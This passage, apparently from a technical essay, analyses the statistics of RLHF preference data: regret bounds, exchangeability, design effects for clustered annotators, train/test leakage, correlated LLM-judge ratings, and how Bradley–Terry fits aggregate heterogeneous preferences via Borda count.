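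The clarity of people's preferences is harder to check. Luo and colleagues measure it with a *margin condition*, which requires that the share of prompts on which the best response beats a rival with probability below $\tfrac12 + t$ be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and larger values mean clearer preferences. They then bound the *regret*, the average reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, by a multiple of the squared reward error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$.

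If the squared error is 0.001, the regret bound is about 0.03 when $\alpha = ½$ and 0.1 without any margin condition, ignoring constants. If annotators have clear preferences under one instruction sheet and unclear ones under another, a guarantee that covers both must use the smaller $\alpha$. To simulate unclear preferences, Luo and colleagues trained networks on 16,384 comparisons and replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of them. Regret was larger and varied more between runs as they replaced more probabilities.

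The mixture argument does not increase the number of comparisons such a theorem requires, but that number may already be far too large. With ten input dimensions, as in the simulations, and smoothness $\beta = 1$, the slower term shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 4,096 times as many comparisons. Inputs to a language model have far more than ten dimensions, which makes the theorem more useful for showing which properties of the data matter than for choosing the size of a dataset.

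### Error averaged over states

Bounds on the error in the realized state do not limit the error averaged over states. Return to the single pair of responses that A wins with probability 0.7 under one instruction sheet and 0.4 under the other, and suppose the developer collects 10,000 labels from one wave. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval around the observed share with half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.014.$$

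In each state, the interval contains the realized probability more than 99% of the time, which exceeds the guaranteed 95% because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The interval would contain 0.55 only if the observed share were between about 0.536 and 0.564, which is more than 27 standard deviations from the mean in either state. The probability of this is below $10^{-150}$.

More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around 0.7 or 0.4 and excludes 0.55. With only 50 labels, the half-width is 0.19, and the interval contains 0.55 about 77% of the time because it is so wide.

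The effect on the fitted reward is just as clear. In a large dataset, the predicted probability matches the realized one, and the expected losses are as follows:

| | Fitted under the first sheet (0.7) | Fitted under the second sheet (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in the realized state | 0.611 | 0.673 |
| Expected loss under the other sheet | 0.865 | 0.795 |
| Expected loss averaged over both sheets | 0.738 | 0.734 |
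| Loss if the reward model rates A and B equally | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In both cases the fitted reward beats equal ratings in the state that produced it, but on average over the two sheets it does worse than a reward model that learned nothing. A held-out test set from the same wave would not reveal this, because its labels come from the same state.

The total error for a reward function $r$ splits into two parts. Write $R_Q(r)$ for its expected loss in the realized state, $\bar R(r)$ for its loss averaged over states, and $L_n(r)$ for its training loss. Then

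$$\bar R(r) - L_n(r) = \big[\bar R(r) - R_Q(r)\big] + \big[R_Q(r) - L_n(r)\big].$$

Learning theory bounds the second bracket, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The first bracket depends on how the realized state differs from the others, not on $n$, so a developer can reduce it only by collecting data from several states. The preference probability has a standard deviation of 0.15 between sheets, so averaging over nine waves, each with its own coin toss and many labels, estimates 0.55 with a standard error of about 0.05. With a single wave, the standard error is at least 0.15, however large the wave is.

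### Hoeffding's inequality without independence

Some inequalities for exchangeable data make no reference to latent states at all. Barber (2024), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*, proves bounds that hold for any finite exchangeable list, including a closed batch of labels to which de Finetti's theorem does not apply. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ be exchangeable labels of 0 or 1, let $\bar Y$ be the average of all $N$ of them, and fix weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ with $n \le N$. In these terms, her Hoeffding bound is

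$$P\left( \sum_{i=1}^n w_i (Y_i - \bar Y) \ge \|w\| \sqrt{\frac{(1+\epsilon_N)\log(1/\delta)}{2}} \right) \le \delta,$$

where $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the price of exchangeability and shrinks like $\log N / N$. It is 0.044 for 100 labels and 0.0009 for 10,000, so the bound is at most about 2% wider than its i.i.d. version in either case.

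If no weight is negative, the bound needs no extra allowance for exchangeability. This covers the ordinary average of $n$ labels, for which the half-width at $n = 10{,}000$ is again 0.014. Negative weights require some allowance. In Barber's example, a list contains the values $+1$ and $-1$ in random order. Their difference is always 2 in size, whereas two independent draws from the same values would be equal half the time, so the variance of the difference is twice as large as under independence.

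The bound is centred on $\bar Y$, the average of the $N$ values on the list, and never on the average over states. If the list is a file of labels, the bound limits how far the average of a random part of the file can differ from the average of the whole file. If the labels belong to an infinite exchangeable sequence, $\bar Y$ tends to the realized probability as $N$ grows, and Barber recovers the classical inequality when the sequence is i.i.d.

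Negative weights are useful for comparing training and test data. Suppose a developer shuffles 10,000 labels, holds out 1,000, and gives each training label a weight of $1/9{,}000$ and each held-out label a weight of $-1/1{,}000$. The weights sum to zero, so $\bar Y$ cancels, and the bound applies directly to the difference between the two observed shares. The shares differ by less than 0.045 with probability at least 95%. This result needs no assumption about annotators, but it covers only labels that were in the shuffle.

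Barber's Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the labels, so it is tighter when people mostly agree. If 99% of annotators in a long wave prefer A, the half-width for 10,000 labels falls from 0.014 to about 0.003. Both bounds apply to a quantity fixed in advance, such as the share of wins or the loss of a given reward function. A developer who picks the reward function using the same labels still needs a uniform bound over the class of reward functions.

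### When deployment meets another state

Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that a learner should care about the future of the sequence that supplied its training data, not about an average over "inaccessible alternative dynamical systems". They point out that Norbert Wiener made a similar argument about weather forecasting in 1956. The atmosphere that produced the past records will also produce tomorrow's weather, so a forecaster has no use for accuracy in atmospheres that might have existed instead.

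This is right for some uses of a reward model. A developer who wants to predict more labels from the same annotators, under the same instructions, needs only a small error in the realized state. So does a developer who chose the instructions deliberately and wants a model that follows them. If the first sheet defines what the developer means by a good response, how people would answer under the second sheet doesn't matter.

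Their argument also assumes that the process behind the training data "must continue to provide the testing data", and labelling projects often violate this assumption. InstructGPT's developers changed the labelers' priorities between training and the final evaluations, so the process was in a different state when it produced the test data. A new vendor or a revised interface can have the same effect. Unlike Wiener's other atmospheres, these other states are accessible, and a developer may encounter one as soon as the next contract begins.

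The error averaged over states is appropriate if the state for the next wave of annotators is a new draw from the same mixing measure, for example because the developer again tosses a coin to choose the sheet. It may be the wrong measure for deployment, because the people who use the finished assistant have never seen either sheet, and the mixing measure may give no weight to a state that resembles them. In that case, neither kind of error describes how well the reward model predicts their preferences.

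A developer can still work out how much a given change would matter. Suppose two states $Q$ and $Q'$ supply the same pairs, and the first response in pair $X$ wins with probability $\theta_Q(X)$ or $\theta_{Q'}(X)$. For any reward function $r$,

$$R_{Q'}(r) - R_Q(r) = E\big[\big(\theta_Q(X) - \theta_{Q'}(X)\big)\,\Delta_r(X)\big],$$

because the logistic loss for the two possible labels differs by exactly the reward gap. In the example, moving from the first sheet to the second lowers A's probability by 0.3, and the fitted gap is 0.85, so the expected loss rises by 0.25, from 0.611 to 0.865.

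Large fitted gaps therefore risk a high loss if preferences on those pairs may change. Halving the gap in the example would raise the loss in the realized state by only 0.02, to 0.631, and lower the loss under the other sheet by 0.11, to 0.758. Whether halving it is worthwhile depends on how likely the other sheet is, and labels from a single wave contain no information about that.

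## How many independent comparisons a clustered dataset is worth

Most preference datasets fall between one state shared by all labels and a fresh state for every label. A project hires a limited number of annotators, gives each many comparisons, and collects the labels in several waves. Two labels tend to resemble each other if they share an annotator, a prompt or a wave. A *cluster* is a group of comparisons that share such a source of dependence, and the *intraclass correlation* ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same cluster. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent labels that would estimate an average as precisely as the dependent ones.

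### The design effect

Suppose $n$ labels each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of all $n^2$ covariances, divided by $n^2$. Each label paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$, and the other $n(n-1)$ terms contribute $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

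If the labels instead fall into independent clusters of $k$, each label correlates with only $k-1$ others. The variance is then $\sigma^2/n$ times

$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho,$$

which survey statisticians call the *design effect*, and the effective sample size is $n/D$. When $\rho = 0$ every label counts in full, and when $\rho = 1$ each cluster counts as a single label.

If all labels share one state, then $k = n$, and the effective sample size $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however large $n$ becomes. With $G$ clusters, the upper bound is $G/\rho$.

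In the example where A wins with probability 0.7 under one instruction sheet and 0.4 under the other, $\rho$ is 1/11. For 10,000 labels this gives:

| How the sheets are assigned | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error for the average of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for everybody | 910 | 11 | 0.150 |
| One toss for each of 100 groups of 100 labels | 10 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
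| A fresh toss for every label | 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 |

All three effective sample sizes are for estimating the average over states, which is the right target for a developer who will toss the coin again for the next wave and wants to predict its labels. If everybody received the same sheet and the developer wants A's probability under that sheet, all 10,000 labels count, because they are i.i.d. given the sheet. With 100 groups, all 10,000 also count if the target is the average probability among those particular groups. With a fresh toss for every label, the developer can use the data to estimate 0.55 very precisely, but not to estimate 0.7 or 0.4 separately.

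The same factor applies to the fitted reward gap. With 100 groups, the gap of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.064, while the formula for independent labels gives 0.020.

A reward model has many parameters, and one dataset can have a different effective sample size for each of them. The error in a fitted parameter depends on the products of label noise $\varepsilon_i$ and feature difference $u_i$, so the effective sample size depends on whether these products are correlated within a cluster. Suppose an annotator tends to pick the response on the left. If the interface randomizes the sides, this habit pushes the estimated value of length up in some comparisons and down in others, and the products are uncorrelated. But if the annotator likes long responses, each of their comparisons pushes the estimate up. A dataset from 40 people can therefore give a precise estimate of the reward for correct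 code, if they all agree about it, but only a rough estimate of how much people in general like long answers.

### Swapping annotators, prompts, responses or waves

Records that include the annotators' names are not exchangeable, but if the developer recruited Ann and Bob in the same way, swapping all of Ann's labels with all of Bob's may leave the joint distribution unchanged. A dataset is *partially exchangeable* if some such swaps leave its joint distribution unchanged but not every reordering of the records does.

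Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, explain how de Finetti's theorem extends to such data. Arrange the labels in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt, and suppose each prompt comes with one fixed pair of responses. The table is *separately exchangeable* if permuting whole rows and whole columns leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The Aldous–Hoover theorem states that every infinite table of this kind has the same distribution as one generated by

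$$Y_{ij} = F(U, A_i, B_j, E_{ij}),$$

where $F$ is a fixed function and all the variables on the right are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* (2025) cites a preprint by Hoover from 1979 and a paper by Aldous from 1981 for the result.

The variable $A_i$ represents what is specific to annotator $i$, $B_j$ what is specific to prompt $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the randomness in a single judgment. $U$ affects the whole table, so it corresponds to the latent population state. For binary labels, $U$ determines a function $W$, and annotator $i$ prefers the first response to prompt $j$ with probability $W(A_i, B_j)$. If $W$ is constant, the labels are i.i.d. given $U$, as in de Finetti's theorem.

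To find the variance of the average, fix $U$ and suppose that two labels have correlation $\rho_A$ if they share only an annotator and $\rho_B$ if they share only a prompt. When $I$ annotators each label the same $J$ prompts, every label shares its annotator with $J-1$ others and its prompt with $I-1$ others. The design effect is therefore

$$D = 1 + (J-1)\rho_A + (I-1)\rho_B.$$

For example, when $\rho_A = \rho_B = 0.05$, 10,000 labels from 40 annotators who all label the same 250 prompts are worth about 650 independent ones. If no two annotators share a prompt, this rises only to about 740, and with 40 annotators no number of prompts can raise it above $40/0.05 = 800$. If 400 annotators each label 25 prompts that no one else labels, the 10,000 labels are worth about 4,500.

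Which units a developer may swap depends on how they entered the dataset:

- Annotators are interchangeable if they come from one pool and received the same training. Experts and crowdworkers usually are not. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons, and finds substantial disagreement between the two groups.
- Prompts are interchangeable if the developer sampled them from one source. If coding and cooking prompts come in fixed proportions, only prompts on the same subject may be swapped.
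- Responses to a prompt are interchangeable if one model generated them all under the same settings, but not if one comes from last month's model and another from this month's.
- Waves are interchangeable if conditions vary between them without any pattern. They are not if the developer revised the instructions after each wave in response to its results.

Responses need a slightly different version of the theorem, because each comparison involves two responses and renaming one changes both its row and its column. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the form $H(U, U_a, U_b, U_{ab})$ for these *jointly exchangeable* tables. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which $U_a$ and $U_b$ determine the rewards of the two responses and $U_{ab}$ makes the outcome random.

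That survey also notes that no theorem seems to connect the Aldous–Hoover representation to the convergence of predictions. The results of Berti and colleagues provide such a connection for exchangeable sequences. When the data form a table, a developer also has to specify whether the next label will come from a new annotator, a new prompt or both.

### Random splits leak

A random split of the comparisons can put labels from one cluster in both the training set and the test set. The clearest case is InstructGPT, where one ranking of nine responses produces 36 comparisons.

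Suppose the developer holds out a random tenth of all comparisons. If the training set shows that the annotator ranked $a$ above $c$ and $c$ above $b$, it determines the held-out comparison of $a$ with $b$. A reward model that gives each response a single score and fits the two training labels must also get the held-out one right. For rankings of nine responses, the training set determines about 73% of the held-out labels this way. A model that memorized the training comparisons and guessed the rest would score about 87% on the test set, even if it had learned nothing that applies to new prompts.

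Putting all the comparisons from a ranking on the same side of the split removes this leak. InstructGPT's developers kept each ranking's comparisons together in their training batches. The ranking is also the right unit for clustering standard errors.

The held-out unit should be whatever will be new when the reward model is in use. Holding out whole prompts tests the model on new prompts from familiar users and annotators. Splitting by user, as InstructGPT's developers did, tests it on new users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also describes a test on new labelers, in which the developers divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers they had not seen, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The drop of 2.8 percentage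 points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the labelers. The test does not show how well the models would predict labels from people with other instructions, because all five groups worked on the same project.

Testing on new annotators and new prompts together requires more data. If the developer holds out a fifth of each from a complete table, the test set contains 4% of the labels and the training set 64%. The remaining 32% share either an annotator or a prompt with the test set, so the developer has to leave them out.

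### Correlations among human judgments

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) has one of the few designs that can separate the effects of annotators from those of prompts. Seven students each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories, each pair containing one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. For each combination of three model pairings and six questions, the authors fitted a logistic model with random effects for story pair and annotator. The annota­tor effects varied more than the pair effects in 12 of the 18 fits.

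For overall preference, two votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.030. Converting the reported variances on the logistic model's underlying scale gives a higher correlation between two votes by the same annotator, roughly 0.06 to 0.15 depending on the pairing. One annotator preferred the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. At these within-annotator correlations, the votes of seven annotators on each pairing carry at most as much information as about 50 to 120 independent votes, however many stories the annotators read.

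The conclusions depended on the choice of cluster. Resampling story pairs gave 10 intervals out of 18 that excluded an even split, but resampling annotators gave only 5. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in 60% of 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. The model with both random effects gives 43% to 78%, about as wide as an interval from 30 independent votes.

Many published intervals ignore this problem. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generation, resamples 2,696 votes to put error bars on a human ranking of six models, although only seven people voted. Its intervals describe how the ranking might change if the same seven people voted again. If any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 2,696 votes would be worth about 130 independent ones for predicting how other people would vote.

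Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many extra judgments a given correlation requires. Suppose a comparison of two models needs $n_0$ independent judgments and all judgments belong to one cluster. Setting the effective sample size equal to $n_0$ and solving for the actual number gives

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = n_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}.$$

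In Lee's example, one model won 56% of a pilot sample. Detecting a true advantage of that size with 90% power, in a test at the 5% level, takes about 731 independent judgments. With $\rho = 0.001$ the number rises to

$$\frac{731 \times 0.999}{1 - 0.731} \approx 2{,}700.$$

With $\rho = 0.0001$, only about 790 judgments are needed to match 731 independent ones. Once $\rho$ reaches $1/731 \approx 0.0014$, no number is enough, because the effective sample size always stays below $1/\rho$. Such small correlations matter here only because the formula treats all the judgments as one cluster. If each rater formed a separate cluster of ten judgments, $\rho = 0.001$ would give a design effect of 1.009. Lee describes the single cluster as a conservative choice.

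These values of $\rho$ are assumptions. Lee also tested for dependence in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for nearly all pairs of models. Lee concludes that small improvements are hard to detect because the models differ little, not because votes are dependent. However, for a given pair of models, more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote, so the test had almost no chance of detecting such correlation. The test also did not cover correlation between votes by the same visitor.

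Having one vote per prompt also casts doubt on Lee's estimate that win rates vary 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, a curated set of questions. A prompt with a single vote has a win rate of either 0 or 1, so the calculation counts all the chance variation in that vote as variation between prompts.

Shared states make the correlations between judgments positive, which reduces the effective sample size. Sampling without replacement from a fixed group of annotators makes the correlation slightly negative and the average more precise, so Lee's further claim that any dependence between judgments can only reduce the effective sample size does not hold for every design.

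### Repeated ratings by language models

Researchers have measured correlations more thoroughly for language models acting as judges, since a model can rate the same item many times at low cost, but these measurements do not describe human annotators. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, asking each model ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation within an item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even unlimited ratings from the least correlated model in their main comparison would be worth only about two independent ratings.

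Zhang and Martinez also show that ignoring the correlation can bias an estimate as well as narrow its interval. They fitted a model that infers the judge's error rates without human labels and assumes that repeated ratings are independent given the right answer. Under this assumption, a judge that makes the same mistake ten times appears reliable. The model underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings they tried, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

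Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label three sets of language-inference questions. The 32 judges were worth about two independent votes when measured by their errors against a single correct label. When the task was to reproduce how often human annotators chose each label, the panel matched the accuracy of 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels, depending on the question set. The figure was 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the diversity of the judges' errors. Li, Yu and Li also show that greater diversity can go with a less accurate average, so no single effective size describes a panel for every purpose.

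### A shifted mean and correlated noise

The design effect measures random error around an average. If that average differs from what the developer wants to know, a larger effective sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) separates these problems in its hypothesis that annotators who work for long periods in distressing conditions may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper proposes an audit but reports no data on preference labels, and its evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderation.

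Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises by $\delta$ the probability that they choose a certain kind of response. The average probability of choosing that kind of response then rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the increase is 0.03, whether or not the annotators' labels are correlated.

Correlation makes the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200, with one label each and $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is 20.9, so the labels are worth about 48 independent ones. For a pair of equally good responses, a shift of 0.03 is about 1.9 standard errors if the labels are independent but only 0.4 if they are clustered. They chose $\rho = 0.1$ as an illustration and state that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. The story study gives some idea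 of the correlation in human preferences, but its seven students were not working under the shared strain that the hypothesis concerns.

A shift of this size can still affect the final model. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% raises the fitted reward gap by 0.12. In the standard theory, training a language model on the reward multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple.

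A shared influence acts as noise if it varies randomly between clusters, and as a shift if it is the same in all of them. The coin toss for the instruction sheet moves A's probability 0.15 above or below its average of 0.55, so the effect cancels out over many waves. If every wave works under the same strain, collecting more waves doesn't remove the effect. Labels from a single wave are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

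The shift can be large with language-model judges. In the story study, the automatic judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while 55.2% of human votes favored it. All five configurations of the judge leaned the same way, so adding more judges of this kind would not bring the result closer to the human one.

### Standard errors and labelling budgets

The simplest remedy keeps the fitted reward and changes only its standard error. For an average, a *cluster-robust* estimate adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

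$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \Big( \sum_{i \in g} (Y_i - \bar Y) \Big)^2.$$

If labels in a cluster tend to err in the same direction, their deviations accumulate and the estimate grows. If they are independent, the deviations mostly cancel and the estimate is close to the usual one. The analyst therefore doesn't have to know $\rho$ or assume that it is the same in every cluster. For a linear reward, the corresponding covariance matrix is

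$$\hat V = H^{-1} \Big( \sum_{g=1}^{G} s_g s_g^\top \Big) H^{-1}, \qquad s_g = \sum_{i \in g} \hat\varepsilon_i u_i,$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the label minus its fitted probability and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed training loss. If labels share both annotators and prompts, the analyst can compute $\hat V$ once with each kind of cluster, add the two results, and subtract the version that treats each combination of annotator and prompt as its own cluster.

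The analyst can instead resample whole clusters. This means drawing annotators with replacement, keeping all the labels of each annotator drawn, refitting the reward, and repeating this many times. The spread of the fitted gaps estimates their standard error. Resampling individual comparisons would break up the clusters and give roughly the same standard error as the formula for independent labels.

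Both methods require information about which labels belong to the same cluster, which published datasets often omit. *Whose Gold?* reports that preference datasets with several labels per comparison rarely keep each annotator's labels, and that HelpSteer2, for example, provides only aggregated scores without annotator identities. Both methods also require a reasonable number of clusters. With seven annotators, a common correction raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.45, and even this can be too small if some annotators contribute far more labels than others.

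Better standard errors do not make the estimate itself more precise. For that, a developer usually gains more from new clusters than from more labels in the existing ones. Suppose that recruiting and training an annotator costs as much as $c$ labels. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is smallest when each annotator provides about

$$k^\star = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

labels. If recruitment costs as much as 100 labels and $\rho = 0.05$, the best number is about 44. A developer who wants to learn how individual annotators differ needs more labels from each person than this formula suggests.

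When all labels come from one wave and the wave is the cluster, neither method works. The deviations from the overall average sum to zero, so the cluster-robust variance is zero, and resampling a single cluster reproduces the same dataset every time. With two waves of equal size the developer can compute a standard error, but the 95% interval must extend 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 2.3 for nine waves.

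## Learning how people differ from repeated labels by the same person

If a developer recruits a new annotator for every comparison and draws each one independently from the same large pool, the labels are i.i.d., and clustering does not reduce precision. But these labels may not show how much people differ. If A beats B in 55% of comparisons, the annotators may all be nearly indifferent, or they may hold firm and opposite views, and the developer cannot tell which by collecting one label each from more annotators.

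### One label per person reveals only a mean

Suppose person $i$ judges the same pair of responses, A and B, repeatedly, and prefers A with probability $p_i$ each time, independently of their other labels. This is de Finetti's representation applied to one person's labels, and its mixing measure is the distribution of $p_i$ across the pool of people.

If each person labels the pair once, a label favours A with probability $E[p]$, and the data depend on the mixing measure only through this mean. If each person labels it $d$ times, a given list of labels with $w$ wins for A has probability

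$$E\big[p^w (1-p)^{d-w}\big],$$

which expands into powers of $p$ no higher than $d$. The data therefore depend only on the first $d$ moments of the mixing measure, $E[p], \dots, E[p^d]$. They also reveal all of these, because $E[p^k]$ is the probability that a person's first $k$ labels all favour A.

| | Everyone at 0.55 | Half at 0.7, half at 0.4 | A fifth at 0.85, the rest at 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|
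| One label favours A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two labels by one person both favour A | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Three labels by one person all favour A | 0.166 | 0.204 | 0.209 |
| Mean reward gap | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

With one label per person, these populations look identical. Two labels per person distinguish the first population from the other two, and a test at the 5% level with about 950 people would detect the difference 80% of the time. The last two populations have the same mean and variance, so telling them apart takes three labels per person from several thousand people.

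*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in preference data reflects lasting differences between people or answers such as "no preference" that a forced choice conceals. Repeated labels from the same person also help distinguish these. If A and B tie because everyone is indifferent, people will contradict themselves half the time when asked again, whereas they never will if half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B.

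### What a single Bradley–Terry fit learns

Most developers pool the labels and fit one reward. For a single pair, the fitted gap is the log-odds of the average probability, which can have the opposite sign from the average gap. Suppose 60% of people have a reward gap of +2 between A and B, and 40% have a gap of −4. The mean gap is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-4) = -0.4,$$

so B has the higher average reward. But A wins a comparison with probability

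$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.536,$$

and the fitted gap tends to $\log(0.536/0.464) \approx +0.14$. A language model that learns from this reward will favour A.

The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens out, so someone who strongly prefers B chooses it only slightly more often than someone who moderately prefers it. If the minority's gap were −2 instead of −4, the mean gap would be +0.4, but A's share of the labels would rise only from 54% to 58%.

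With more than two responses, the fitted reward ranks them by *Borda count*, which is the probability that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapt it to direct preference optimization. To see why it holds, suppose the data source draws both responses independently from a distribution $D$, and the reward can take any value on each response. Setting the derivative of the expected training loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

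$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b D(b)\,P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

The right side is the Borda count of $a$. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher fitted reward.

If everyone shares one Bradley–Terry reward, the Borda order matches the order of that reward for any $D$. If people differ, the order can depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. Suppose the first two responses appear equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second response also has the highest fitted reward, but at 4% the first one does. The switch happens at about 3.7%, even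 with unlimited data.

Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of people who judge summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries have the highest Borda count, at 0.502 compared with 0.499 for each of the others.

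To see how often sampling matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each alternative appeared, and for 136 of those, the top answer changed. In half of these cases, moving less than 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough. The estimates rely on an assumed model of choice, so they show how easily the ranking could change, but not how often it changes in real reward models.

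A developer who wants responses that win as many comparisons as possible may be content with Borda count, but then has to choose deliberately which alternatives the responses are compared with. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward. They prove, under weak conditions, that only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives the same ranking for all rewards consistent with the choices, which determine each person's rewards only up to a constant. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally. They add that how to combine people's interests is ultimately a social and political question.

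### Anonymous labels and a second label

The average reward cannot be learned from anonymous labels. A wins 53.6% of single labels both in the population with gaps of +2 and −4 and in one where everyone has a gap of +0.14. No method can tell the two populations apart from these labels, but B has the higher average reward in the first and A in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about the annotators, no method can learn the ranking by average reward, for any continuous model of choice with at least two alternatives and two types of people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) showed that one comparison per user can be too few to find the alternative with the highest average utility, even with arbitrarily many users.

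A second label from each person is enough to reveal the disagreement. People who judge the pair twice contradict themselves 14% of the time in the population with gaps of +2 and −4, but would do so 50% of the time if everyone had a gap of +0.14.

Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct the likelihood. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the mean gap and $V$ for the variance of the gap between people. A Taylor expansion around the mean gives

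$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

The usual fit keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator (a method that minimizes an average loss over the records) can consistently estimate $V$ from anonymous labels. With two labels per person, they estimate it by

$$V \approx \frac{P(\text{both labels favour A}) - P(\text{one label favours A})^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

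The numerator is the covariance between a person's two labels, which equals the variance of $p$. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function gives an approximate variance of the gap. The developer can train a model to predict both of a person's choices on any two pairs, then evaluate it with the same pair in both places, so the two labels don't have to be for the same pair.

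The approximation becomes poor when people disagree strongly. For the gaps of +2 and −4, the true probability of choosing A is 0.536. At the mean gap of −0.4, the usual formula gives 0.401 and the corrected one gives 0.475. The correction therefore removes only about half the error and still predicts a majority for B.

An exact method exists if the developer can get a label from every type of person on every pair, and the types are equally common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are

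$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the gap of type $u$. The developer can therefore learn the average gap from unanimous panels alone. In the example, a representative panel has three people with a gap of +2 and two with a gap of −4. The sum is −2, so unanimous votes for B are about seven times as common as unanimous votes for A. However, only about one panel in 540 is unanimous.

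Shirali and colleagues show that methods that train the language model directly on the labels cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss that leads such a method to the right policy must ignore every panel that disagrees. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels but takes more training and memory.

They also tested the unanimous-panel method by training Llama-3-8B on dialogues with simulated labels from three types of people who preferred different lengths. The reward model agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on anonymous labels. This comparison gives the unanimous-panel method an advantage, because they redrew labels from the three simulated people until all agreed and counted the result as one record.

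### How many labels each person must give

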